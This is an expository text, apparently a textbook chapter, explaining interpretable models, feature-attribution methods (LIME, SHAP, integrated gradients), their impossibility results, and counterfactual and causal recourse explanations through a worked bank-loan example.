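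The refused applicant's new score is −1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −2.5, the same as before, but her postcode now counts against her by half a point. Each formula faithfully explains its own output, yet the two explanations disagree about her postcode. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set. A later section discusses whether she could use the disagreement to challenge the refusal.

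Rudin argues that a simple model is more likely to perform well when outcomes are noisy, meaning that people with identical inputs have different outcomes. In that case, complex models do worse on new cases, so analysts have to use simpler families, in which a larger share of the models perform about equally well. If the set of good models is large, and simple models can approximate complex ones, some of the good models are probably simple.

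Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), had seen this in practice. His models performed equally well on test data with 27 to 36 features, and his scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connections. Still, Rudin concludes only that an accurate simple model is likely to exist, so the bank has to try fitting one to its own data to find out.

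### Where readability runs out

Rudin makes her strongest claims about tables of data with meaningful columns. She accepts that neural networks dominate in images and language, and attributes this to the lack of noise, since a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, went further and claimed that interpretable models can solve even the most difficult computer vision benchmarks. But Rudin defines an interpretable model broadly, as one whose form is constrained so that it is useful to someone or fits what people know about the subject. A neural network can meet that definition even though nobody could work through its calculations by hand.

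A second problem with images is that individual pixels have no fixed meaning. The same pixel may belong to a chair in one photograph and to a wall in the next, so people would learn nothing from a weight on that pixel. Tabular data can have this problem too. If software condensed each customer's browsing history into 50 numbers, a formula that gave the 17th number a weight of 3 could be short, but the customer could not understand it.

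Size also limits how easily people can read a model. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, counted the pieces that a reviewer would have to inspect in models trained on 24 real datasets. Models from the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a leading method for fitting GAMs, averaged 2,278 table entries, compared with 1,674 end points for XGBoost, an opaque method that adds up the outputs of many decision trees. RuleFit, which selects rules from a collection of trees, needed only 133 pieces.

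Krishnamoorthy acknowledges that the comparison is rough. It is probably unfair to EBM, because hundreds of entries can form one curve that a person can read at a glance. But Koike finds that the curves and contour maps from such methods are often too irregular for experts to check against existing knowledge of the subject. A later section covers experiments on whether people can follow even short models.

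### What readability costs in accuracy

TabArena, a public benchmark, compares methods on 51 datasets. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives its full ranking as of 31 October 2026. The ratings work like chess ratings. According to *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026), a method with a 400-point lead should win about 91 per cent of comparisons. The last column shows the average share of a method's error that switching to the best method for each dataset would remove.

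| Method | Can people read it? | Rating | Avoidable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | No | 1,957 | 4% |
| XGBoost, tuned | No | 1,336 | 18% |
| EBM, tuned | Yes, if the curves are simple | 1,220 | 21% |
| Linear model, tuned | Yes, if it has few terms | 949 | 35% |

Kumo-Tabular is a tabular foundation model, a neural network trained in advance on a very large number of tables. Such a network takes a bank's past cases and a new applicant as a single input and makes a prediction without further training.

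EBM predicts almost as well as XGBoost. XGBoost's lead of 116 points means that it should win about two comparisons in three, by a small margin. On Krishnamoorthy's 24 datasets, the two had almost the same AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. EBM scored 0.9080, XGBoost 0.9079 and the much shorter RuleFit models 0.9003.

The newest opaque models have a much larger lead over tuned EBM. When *TabArena* (2025) introduced the benchmark, the leading method was 333 rating points ahead, and the lead is now 737. Ratings from different sets of competitors are not strictly comparable, but the change is too large to dismiss.

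The gap is smaller on small datasets. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared models on regression datasets with fewer than 2,000 rows and 10 features. TabPFN, a tabular foundation model, had the best average rank at 1.63. EBM came second with 2.26, and XGBoost had 3.30. But Jia and colleagues had used TabPFN to find which features act together and had given EBM four of these combinations as extra terms.

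Averages hide large differences between datasets. In *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression nearly matched XGBoost on one dataset, scoring 0.701 against 0.716, but scored 0.476 against 0.942 on another. Large gaps often arise because features act together. When Koike used EBM to predict bicycle rentals, adding terms for pairs of features halved the typical error, from 99.8 to 49.4.

*Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods in which combinations of models gained 3 to 5 points of AUC, on a scale of 100. Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, tested 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. Foundation models had the best average results, and their advantage was greatest where data were scarce or defaults were rare. A lender today might therefore lose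 accuracy by using a scorecard, despite Hoadley's experience.

Rudin was right that a readable model need not be less accurate than an opaque one, and on many tabular datasets the difference is still very small. But she was comparing readable models with the opaque models of 2018. A developer should expect a readable model to be somewhat less accurate than the best opaque models of 2026 until a test shows otherwise.

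### Choosing a model

Rudin proposed that for certain high-stakes decisions, regulators should forbid an opaque model wherever a readable one performs equally well. If the best opaque models are nearly always slightly more accurate, that rule would rarely apply. Her weaker proposal, which has held up better, would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate readable models are on the same task, so that others could judge whether the difference justifies using the opaque one.

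If a decision matters to someone and the inputs have plain meanings, a developer should fit a short readable model, a generalized additive model and the strongest opaque model available, then compare them on cases that none of them was trained on. If the difference in accuracy could be due to chance, she should use the shortest model. If it is larger, she should translate it into consequences, such as how many more people per thousand a bank would wrongly refuse if it used the readable model. Because it could harm those people, the readable model is not automatically the fairer choice.

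However, people catch some errors only because they can read the model. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped her team find faults in the data, and correcting those faults improved the predictions significantly.

For images and free text, or when an opaque model is better by enough to matter, the developer will need a post hoc explanation and tests of whether that explanation is faithful to the model. When little is at stake, the developer can choose a model based on accuracy and cost.

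A readable model still does not show what causes the outcome it predicts. Rudin points out that past crimes help predict future ones without causing them. Likewise, neither of the bank's two formulas shows whether moving house would make an applicant more likely to repay, whatever weight it gives to postcode.

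## Dividing a decision among its inputs

The most common kind of post hoc explanation is a feature attribution, which gives each feature a numerical share of an output. For the refused applicant, the natural shares are the points that each feature added to her score: −2 for income, −0.5 for savings and 0 for postcode. Nobody can read such points off an opaque model, so a method has to work out the shares by running the model on other inputs. The bank's formula is a good first test of these methods because anyone can check the results by hand.

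### Fitting a simple model near the case

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a simple imitation of a model that only has to be right near one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, described the procedure:

1. Split the case into parts that a person would recognise, such as the words in a text or the patches of similar pixels in a photograph.
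2. Make many copies of the case, removing a random selection of parts from each. A removed word disappears, and a removed patch turns grey.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the outputs.
4. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
5. Fit a weighted sum of at most K parts to the outputs, so that errors on heavily weighted copies count for more. The coefficients are the explanation.

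In symbols, if f is the model and π stands for the weights in step 4, the explanation is the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where L is the squared error of g on the weighted copies and Ω is a penalty for complexity.

Removing a feature from a loan application needs some interpretation, because every applicant has an income. Suppose it means replacing her value with the average, 0. Replacing her postcode never changes the score, so her copies produce only four different results:

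| Income | Savings | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.5 | −2.5 | Refused |
| −1 | 0 | −2 | Refused |
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | Refused |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Approved |

A sum that subtracts 2 points for her income and 0.5 for her savings fits the scores exactly, so LIME recovers these natural shares.

The result changes if the bank explains the decision instead of the score, counting a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0. No weighted sum fits three refusals and one approval exactly. If every copy counts equally, the best fit gives income and savings ½ each, although income took four times as many points off her score as savings did. If D is the number of replaced features and σ is 1, copies close to the original get much more weight, and the two shares drop to about 0.06 each, because the model refuses nearly all of those close copies and there is little variation to explain. The method does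 not determine the right value of σ.

LIME can still expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it correctly classified 94 per cent of the posts held back for testing. But LIME's explanations highlighted words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, 99 per cent of them in the atheism class.

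The choice of parts limits what LIME can find. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no patch of the picture accounts for the label, since the tint is everywhere. A weighted sum fits badly if the model's output bends sharply even close to the case, so Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting how well it fits. They considered the method fairly robust to its random sampling, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that the sampling adds uncertainty to the explanation. A bank can check for this uncertainty by running LIME twice on the same case with different random copies.

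### Shapley values

In 1953, the mathematician and economist Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide what a group earns among its members. The members join one at a time, and each receives the amount the group's earnings change when they join. Because that amount depends on who joined earlier, each member's final share is their average amount over every possible order.

In an explanation, the members are the features, and the total is the model's output. If v(S) is the expected output when the explainer knows only the features in group S, the share of feature i is

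φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every group S that leaves out i, and n is the number of features. The fraction with factorials is the proportion of orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on this idea. They proved that, once v is fixed, only one way of assigning shares meets three requirements. The shares and the average output must sum to the model's output. A missing feature must get 0. And if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, its share must not fall.

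The difficulty is in v(S), because the bank's formula cannot run without an income. The usual solution is to average the output over many possible incomes, and there are two ways to choose them. The explainer can draw incomes from all applicants, which breaks the link between income and postcode. Or she can draw them only from applicants with the same postcode, which keeps the link. Using the earlier assumptions, in which income and postcode have a correlation of 0.8, the two versions differ in one row:

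| Features known | Average score, link broken | Average score, link kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Income | −2 | −2 |
| Postcode | 0 | −1.6 |
| Income and postcode | −2 | −2 |

Savings are independent of the other inputs and take off 0.5 whenever they join. If the link between income and postcode is broken, income takes off 2 whether it joins before or after postcode, and postcode changes nothing. If the link is kept, income takes off 2 when it joins before postcode, but only 0.4 when it joins after, because postcode has already taken off 1.6. Income's average contribution is then −1.2. Postcode takes off 1.6 when it joins before income and nothing when it joins after, so its average is −0.8.

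| Version | Income | Savings | Postcode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link broken | −2 | −0.5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Link kept | −1.2 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −2.5 |

The number of groups grows from eight with three features to more than a billion with 30, so Lundberg and Lee estimate the shares from a sample of groups with a method called Kernel SHAP. It fits a weighted sum to altered copies, as LIME does, but weights the copies differently, in the one way that produces Shapley values. With ten features, a copy that keeps only one of the original values counts 70 times as much as a copy that keeps five.

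### Should the links between features stay?

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using an average of the model's output that preserves the correlations between features. Because this average is hard to compute, they approximated it by treating the features as independent, which is exact only if they are. Janzing and colleagues replied that the approximation was conceptually right and the definition wrong, and warned against "improving" SHAP by restoring the correlations.

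Their simplest example has two features that are always equal, both 0 or both 1 with equal probability, and a model that returns the first feature and ignores the second. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above average. If the calculation keeps the link between the features, the ignored feature gets half of that 0.5. This is hard to accept as an account of what the model did. The refused applicant could reasonably ask why her postcode has a share of −0.8 when changing the postcode on her form would not affect her score. The shares also depend on which columns the bank lists. If it deleted postcode from its files, income's share would go from −1.2 to −2, although the formula and her score would not change.

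Breaking the links also causes a problem, because the explainer then runs the model on people who could not exist. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) considers data in which two features are always equal. Someone can change a model's outputs for combinations that never occur, and so change the shares of credit without changing the prediction for any real case. For instance, a model that returns the first feature, one that returns the second and one that returns their average all make the same prediction for every real person. If the explainer breaks the links, it gives all the credit to the first feature for the first model, all to the second feature for the second model, and half to each for the third. If it keeps the links, it gives half to each feature for all three models.

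So the dispute is about whether an explanation should distinguish between models whose outputs match for every real person. Someone explaining a refusal has reason to distinguish them, since the applicant wants to know how this formula reached this score and may need to challenge a figure that went into it. A biologist using a model to find which measurements carry information about a disease has less need to, because it hardly matters to her which of two duplicate measurements the model used. These are the two aims in the title of the 2020 paper by Chen and colleagues, *True to the Model or True to the Data?* In practice, software largely settles the matter, since the most widely used SHAP package breaks the links between inputs, according to Günther and colleagues.

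Neither version shows what would happen if the applicant's circumstances changed. To show that, the explainer would have to replace each average in the table with the result of an intervention in the world. The shares would then be −2, −0.5 and 0 in the sorting model, where income affects postcode, and −1.2, −0.5 and −0.8 in the place model, where postcode affects income. The version that keeps the link would therefore be right about the world only in the place model. *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues that measuring the importance of several features together requires causal context.

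### Compared with whom?

All these shares measure the applicant against the average applicant. This reference is the baseline, and changing it changes the shares. Lundberg and Lee show that for a weighted sum of independent features, each share is

weight × (applicant's value − baseline average)

Suppose the bank compares her with a group of approved applicants who average 0.5 on each feature, and so have an average score of 1.5. Income's share becomes 2 × (−1 − 0.5) = −3 and savings' share becomes −0.5 − 0.5 = −1. The two shares add up to −4, which is the difference between her score and the group's average.

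A different baseline can change the order of the features, as the earlier comparison with her neighbour did, or reverse the sign of a share. Measured against refused applicants with an average income of −1.5, her income has a share of +1, so it counts in her favour. If she wants to know why she was not approved, approved applicants are a better baseline than everybody.

The amount to divide also depends on whether the baseline is one person or a group. Suppose the output is the decision, with 1 for a refusal. The average applicant has a score of 0 and gets the loan, so using that applicant as the baseline leaves a difference of 1 to divide between a refused applicant's features. But the bank refuses half of all applicants, so using everybody as the baseline gives an average output of ½ and leaves only ½ to divide.

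### Gradients and saliency maps

For a neural network, shares based on the gradient take less computation. The gradient measures how fast the output changes as each input changes, and software can calculate it for all the inputs at once. Early saliency maps took the score for a label such as "dog" as the output and coloured each pixel of an image according to its gradient.

Gradients can miss a feature that clearly mattered. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a model with one input, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the curve is flat, so the gradient is 0, although the input is the only reason that the output is 1. Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the case:

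shareᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the model, x is the case, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the case. In the example, the line from 0 to 2 passes through the rising part of the curve, so the input gets a share of 1. For the loan formula, the gradients are constant, and the shares from a baseline of 0 are again −2, −0.5 and 0. In practice, the software approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

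For images, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an all-black picture as the baseline. The first factor in the formula is then 0 for every black pixel, so these pixels get a share of 0 however much the model relies on them. A radiologist who sees no highlighting on a black region of a scan therefore cannot conclude that the model ignored it.

The method also has a uniqueness proof. Among methods that add up gradients along a single path, only the one that uses a straight line always gives equal shares to features with interchangeable roles and equal values. Integrated gradients and Shapley values can give different answers even for very simple models. For a model that returns the smaller of two inputs, with baselines of 0 and actual values of 1 and 3, integrated gradients give the whole output to the first input, while Shapley values give each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that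 preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. A later section covers how often the answers differ in practice and how people can deliberately manipulate the methods.

### What the same shares can hide

Suppose two other banks use cut-offs. The strict bank uses the rule from the earlier examples, refusing anyone whose income or savings are below 0. The lenient bank refuses only people whose income and savings are both below 0. Both banks would refuse the applicant and approve the baseline, a person with an income of 0 and savings of 0.

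| Income below 0? | Savings below 0? | Strict bank | Lenient bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Approves | Approves |
| Yes | No | Refuses | Approves |
| No | Yes | Refuses | Approves |
| Yes | Yes | Refuses | Refuses |

At the strict bank, the first feature to join causes the refusal, while at the lenient bank the second does. The other feature adds nothing in either case. Averaging over both orders gives income and savings a share of ½ each at both banks. If the applicant raised only her income to 0, the lenient bank would approve her but the strict bank would still refuse her. Someone who knew only the shares could not tell her whether that change would be enough.

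A share of 0 can mislead as well. If a feature raises the output by 1 when it joins first and lowers it by 1 when it joins after another feature, its Shapley value is 0, even though it changes the output every time. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of cancer trials that treated eligibility criteria with Shapley values close to 0 as having no effect on survival. The effect may have been negligible, but the Shapley values alone could not establish that. A large share does not prove that a feature is related to the outcome either, because the feature may be a suppressor variable. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* shows that this can happen in non-linear models too.

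### Guessing the model's behaviour from the shares

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a theorem that generalizes this problem to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the output and the average baseline output. It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the share it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear.

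The theorem concerns someone who wants to know how the output changes when one feature moves within a certain range of its present value. She has two possibilities in mind, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls. It rests on two assumptions:

- The feature varies continuously over an interval wider than that range, and some of the baseline lies in the interval but outside the range.
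- The model comes from a family rich enough to combine either behaviour inside the range with simple shapes, made of straight pieces, outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

Under these assumptions, any rule for choosing between the two possibilities from the shares alone has

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where specificity is the rule's lowest chance of being right over all models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity is its lowest chance of being right over all models with the second. Tossing a coin already achieves ½ for each, so the rule cannot guarantee anything better than guessing.

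The reason is easiest to see with a single feature, where completeness fixes the share as the output minus the baseline output. Imagine two models that use only income, with a baseline income of 0. The first model's score is twice the income. The second model's score is −2 at an income of −1, falls to −3 at −0.75 and then climbs to 0 at an income of 0. For an applicant with an income of −1, both models give income a share of −2, but a small pay rise would raise her score under the first model and lower it under the second. The proof generalizes this example by fixing the model's behaviour near the case and adjusting its behaviour farther away until the share equals any chosen number.

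A guarantee that fails for some conceivable model might still hold for the networks people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested trained networks. They trained ten on each of eight datasets and used the shares to predict whether raising a feature would help more than lowering it, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They then varied the feature to check the predictions. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the case, did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, where each pixel counted as a feature, none of the methods did much better than guessing.

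Some ways of predicting a model's behaviour still work despite the theorem. For a linear model, the shares determine the behaviour exactly. Plain gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes if the model is smooth at that point. Anyone who can run the model can also try the change directly. In one example, where the output cannot change faster than a known rate, about 20,000 runs are enough to check ten features for an effect of more than 1 per cent. The check gives no false alarms and has a better than 90 per cent chance of catching a real effect. A bank that wants to know whether a higher income would help this applicant should therefore run the model with higher incomes rather than infer the answer from a SHAP value.

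### When shares narrow down the possibilities

Günther and colleagues start from what the recipient already knows. Let F be the set of models that she thinks the bank might be using. Her score rules out some of them, and the shares may rule out more. They call an explanation informative if the models left after she sees the shares have a lower Rademacher complexity than the models left after she sees only the score. This quantity measures how well the functions in a set can match random labels:

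Rₙ(F) = average of [ largest value, over f in F, of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

The xᵢ are n random cases, and each σᵢ is +1 or −1, chosen by a coin toss. If learning the shares barely changes the number, the model could still make almost any decision about other people.

Suppose the applicant knows that the bank uses a weighted sum and that every feature averages 0. She can divide her shares of −2, −0.5 and 0 by her values of −1, −0.5 and −1 to get the weights 2, 1 and 0, which are the whole formula. But Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP values with the links broken are not informative to someone who knows only that the model is a decision tree of unknown depth.

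A person's SHAP values depend only on the model's overall average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with hers, such as her income combined with somebody else's savings. A deep enough tree can isolate those exact values in very thin slices, so its outputs elsewhere can change without affecting her SHAP values, as long as the average stays the same. This holds even for additive models built from such trees, where SHAP recovers each feature's contribution for her exactly.

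The proof assumes that the outputs are bounded, that the features vary continuously and that the software computes the shares without error. Limiting the depth of the trees makes SHAP informative again if n is large enough. Similarly, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but become informative if they are bounded and can change only at a limited rate.

An explanation that only divides one decision among its inputs need not reveal anything about other decisions. "Your income accounts for −2 of the difference from average" can be accurate for any model. But an applicant who reads that sentence will almost certainly conclude that more income would help, or that the bank treats people like her similarly, and those conclusions need extra assumptions. Günther and colleagues argue that an explanation ought to constrain what the model does at other points,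 because every practical method already probes the model there.

Providers can supply some of what is missing. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a heart disease model and a 43-year-old patient whose age has a SHAP value of −0.22. Among similar patients, the SHAP value for age may rise with age, so a doctor might expect the model to predict a higher risk if this patient were older. In one of the paper's cases the prediction fell instead, because changing a patient's age can also change the SHAP values of other features. The doctor's inference is safe if the model is additive, or nearly additive in the region around the patient.

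Their explanation card takes the 50 most similar patients, plots their shares and adds a band showing how much the predictions changed when only age changed. A wide band means the doctor should not read the plot as the effect of age. The card also shows whether similar patients have similar shares. If the shares stay within tight enough limits over a region that contains real patients, the explanation is also informative in the mathematical sense.

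### What to write down

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* shows that eight popular methods, among them LIME, Kernel SHAP, plain gradients and integrated gradients, all approximate the model with a simpler function, and differ only in the neighbourhood they use and in how they measure error. A table of shares without those settings is therefore impossible to interpret or reproduce. Whoever produces one should record:

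- **The model and the output.** This means the exact version of the model, and whether the shares divide a score, a probability or a yes-or-no decision.
- **The features.** An image explanation depends on whether a part is a pixel or a patch, and Shapley values with the links kept depend on which unused columns are in the list.
- **The baseline.** For a group, the record should state who was in it and when. Bilodeau and colleagues found that integrated gradients gave different results with a baseline of zeros and a baseline of minimum values, and that nobody could know in advance which would suit a task.
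- **The treatment of missing features.** The explainer either broke the links between features or kept them, and if she kept them, she had to estimate them somehow.
- **The settings.** LIME needs the number of copies, the random seed, σ and K. Integrated gradients need the number of steps, and sampled SHAP values need the number of background cases and feature groups.
- **The checks.** SHAP values and integrated gradients should add up to the difference from the baseline, and LIME should come with its error on the altered copies. Where the explainer also varied the features directly, the results belong beside the shares.

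A complete entry for the refused applicant could be short: "These are exact Shapley values for a score of −2.5, calculated with the links between features broken. The comparison group is a set of approved applicants with an average of 0.5 on each feature and an average score of 1.5. Income contributed −3, savings −1 and postcode 0. Changing the postcode on the form had no effect at any value tried."

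## Finding what would have changed the decision

Feature shares show how much each input moved the applicant's score, but not what would have got her the loan. A counterfactual explanation describes a changed input for which the model gives a different output. For example, the bank could tell her, "If your income had been 1.25 higher, we would have approved you," and check this by running the formula once with the higher income.

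Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling anyone who receives an automated decision what would have changed it. They thought this could help people understand the decision, challenge it or get a different one later, without needing to understand how the model works.

### Searching for the nearest approved case

"You would have got the loan if you were a millionaire" is true of nearly everyone and helps nobody, so a good counterfactual changes as little as possible. Wachter and colleagues turned this into a search. Let x be the applicant's actual input, x′ a changed input, f the model, y′ the output she wants and d a measure of distance. The search looks for the x′ that solves

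min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalizes missing the wanted output, and the second penalizes moving away from the real case. The software finds the best x′ for a small λ, then raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to y′. The tools that train a neural network can also run this search by adjusting the input instead of the model's parameters.

For the refused applicant, the target score is 0. If d is the squared straight-line distance, a λ of 1 gives increases of 0.83 in income and 0.42 in savings, which leaves her score at −0.42. A λ of 10 brings the score to −0.05. As λ grows, the answer approaches the nearest approved point, at income +1.0 and savings +0.5. Because the search can stop just short of approval, the bank should run the final answer through the model before sending it.

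A different distance gives a different answer:

| Change | Straight-line distance | Sum of the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Income +1.0 and savings +0.5 | 1.12 | 1.5 |
| Income +1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Savings +2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The mixed change is nearest by the first measure, and income alone by the second. Wachter and colleagues suggest the second, with each change divided by how much that feature usually varies:

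d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance between people's values of feature k and the median of those values. A few extreme cases affect it less than they affect a standard deviation. Adding up the changes also tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes the explanation shorter.

Wachter and colleagues tried several distances on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. For one black student with a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28, they searched for the nearest student with an average predicted grade. Using plain squared distances, and allowing only the two recorded values for race, they got a white student with a grade average of 5.3 and an exam score of 28.9. For another student, the search returned a grade average of −1.6. Grade averages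 cover a much narrower range than exam scores, so the plain distance treated large changes in them as small. With the distance they recommend, the first student's grade average stayed at 3.3 and the exam score rose to 33.5, but the race still changed to white, so the network's prediction for this student depended on race.

### Plausible changes and feasible changes

A search for the nearest case that would have changed the decision can return an impossible one, such as a student with a grade average of −1.6. The problem is worse with images, because the same search can find changes that are too small for people to see but make a classifier relabel a photograph. Researchers already used such searches to fool image classifiers. Wachter and colleagues concluded that a counterfactual has to be possible as well as close to the original case.

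Later methods added this as a constraint. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, whether such a person could exist, from feasibility, whether this applicant could make the necessary changes. A higher credit score is plausible, because many people have one, but an applicant cannot raise hers directly. It rises only when something else does, such as her savings. Some features, like race, never change, and others, like age, can change in only one direction.

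Both tests matter for the loan. Raising only the applicant's savings by 2.5 would bring them to 2, which is more than about 98 per cent of applicants have. Some applicants do have that much, but someone with a below-average income is unlikely to save it soon.

### Choosing among several true answers

All three answers in the table are true, so someone has to decide which ones to show the applicant. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving her several different ones. One way to find them is to start the search from different random points and keep the distinct results. With the bank's formula, every start leads to the same result, so the bank would have to hold one feature fixed at a time instead. The applicant can then use the income answer if she expects a promotion, or the savings answer if she expects an inheritance.

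The bank's interests may differ from hers. A bank that wants deposits might tell her only about savings, which is the most demanding answer for her. It may also want to reveal little about its formula, and Wachter and colleagues count limited disclosure among the advantages of counterfactuals. But from the two single-feature answers, 1.25 and 2.5, she could work out that income counts twice as much as savings.

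This freedom can also hide discrimination. Baron imagines a lender that defines its distance measure so that any change of race counts as larger than any change to another feature. The nearest counterfactuals it sent out would be true, but they would never include race, even if a change of race alone would reverse the decision. A well-meaning lender can get the same result by excluding race from the search because applicants cannot change it.

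Something similar happens with the analyst's alternative formula, 1.5 × income + 0.5 × postcode wealth + 1 × savings. If we measure distance by the sum of the changes, the nearest approval requires income to rise by 1.67. The explanation would leave out postcode, although postcode took half a point off the applicant's score. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual changing someone's race is evidence that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race alone is not evidence that it didn't. They would use statistics about many decisions to detect bias.

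Explaining a decision and giving advice therefore require separate searches. An explanation should include any feature that could have reversed the decision, even one the applicant cannot change. Baron's test for a cause does this by trying every possible value of a feature, or of a group of features, to see whether any of them changes the output. Advice should include only changes the applicant can make.

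### When one change causes another

So far the applicant's savings have not depended on her income. Suppose instead that she saves part of any extra pay, so that each extra unit of income adds 0.5 units of savings. Raising her income by 1.0 now adds 2 points directly and 0.5 through savings, which is exactly enough. She reaches the same nearest approved point as before, but she only has to raise her income. If the bank had told her to raise it by 1.25, she would have aimed 0.25 higher than necessary.

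Karimi and colleagues therefore search for the set of actions that takes the least effort instead of the nearest input, and use a structural causal model to calculate the result of each action. The applicant's savings follow the equation savings = 0.5 × income + U, where U is a background factor. Her savings are −0.5 and her income is −1, so U is 0. If she raises her income to 0, the equation gives savings of 0, and her score is 0.

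Their example uses the rule that Beckers later borrowed, under which a bank lends once income plus five times savings reaches $225,000. An applicant with an income of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 does not qualify. Ordinary counterfactuals would suggest raising income to $100,000 or savings to $30,000. But if the applicant saves 30 per cent of any pay rise, raising income to $85,000 is enough, because savings then grow to $28,000.

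Links between features can also make advice fail. Suppose a better-paid job requires the applicant to buy a car, so each unit of extra income costs her 0.5 of savings. If she raises her income by 1.25, her score reaches only −0.625 and the bank refuses her again. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, changing just the features listed in a counterfactual leads to the counterfactual point only if those features affect no others.

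They also estimated how much effort causal advice could save. They fitted causal equations to a dataset of German loans and considered a 32-year-old man whom the model had classed as risky. The standard method advised him to wait until he was 38. The causal method advised him to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten his repayment period. Across 50 people with unfavourable predictions, the standard advice required 39 per cent more effort on average when the model was a logistic regression and 65 per cent more when it was a decision tree. These figures were calculated as if the fitted equations were true, so they show how much effort people could save if the lender had the right causal model.

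Karimi and colleagues concede that lenders rarely have the full causal model. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites a proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without it. The paper also describes a method that needs only a graph of which quantities affect which and gives advice that works with high probability.

Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models, partly because people can use counterfactuals to find mistakes in their data, and that reason still holds. Suppose the applicant's income was really 0.25 and a clerk had typed −1. Correcting the form would not increase her savings, so the error has to be at least 1.25 to explain the refusal. A real pay rise would also increase her savings, so a rise of 1.0 would be enough to reverse the decision. If the bank gives her one number for both purposes, it will mislead her about one of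 them.

### What readers take for granted

For the remaining examples, the applicant's savings again stay where they are unless she changes them. Even then, she may read more into a counterfactual than it supports. In their paper on explanation cards, Günther and colleagues imagine a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account. A bank refuses her a loan and suggests raising the balance to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. She is probably making three assumptions:

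- **Monotonicity:** going further also works, so a balance of $16,000 would be fine too.
- **Stability of the counterfactual:** the advice survives other changes, such as being two years older.
- **Stability around the input:** people in a similar position would get similar advice.

The bank's simple formula meets the first assumption because no weight is negative. But it fails the second at the nearest approved point, where the applicant's score is exactly 0, so any fall in savings would lead to another refusal.

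A complex model can break all three. Suppose the bank switches to a model made of hundreds of decision trees. Among people with incomes below 1, it approves only those with an income between 0.2 and 0.4 and savings between −0.6 and −0.4, because a few past borrowers in that range happened to repay. The advice "raise your income by 1.25" is correct, since it takes the applicant to an income of 0.25 with savings of −0.5. But the bank refuses her if she raises her income by 1.5, or if she raises it by 1.25 and also adds 0.2 to her savings. It also refuses a friend with an income of −1.1 and the same savings who follows the same advice, because his income reaches only 0.15.

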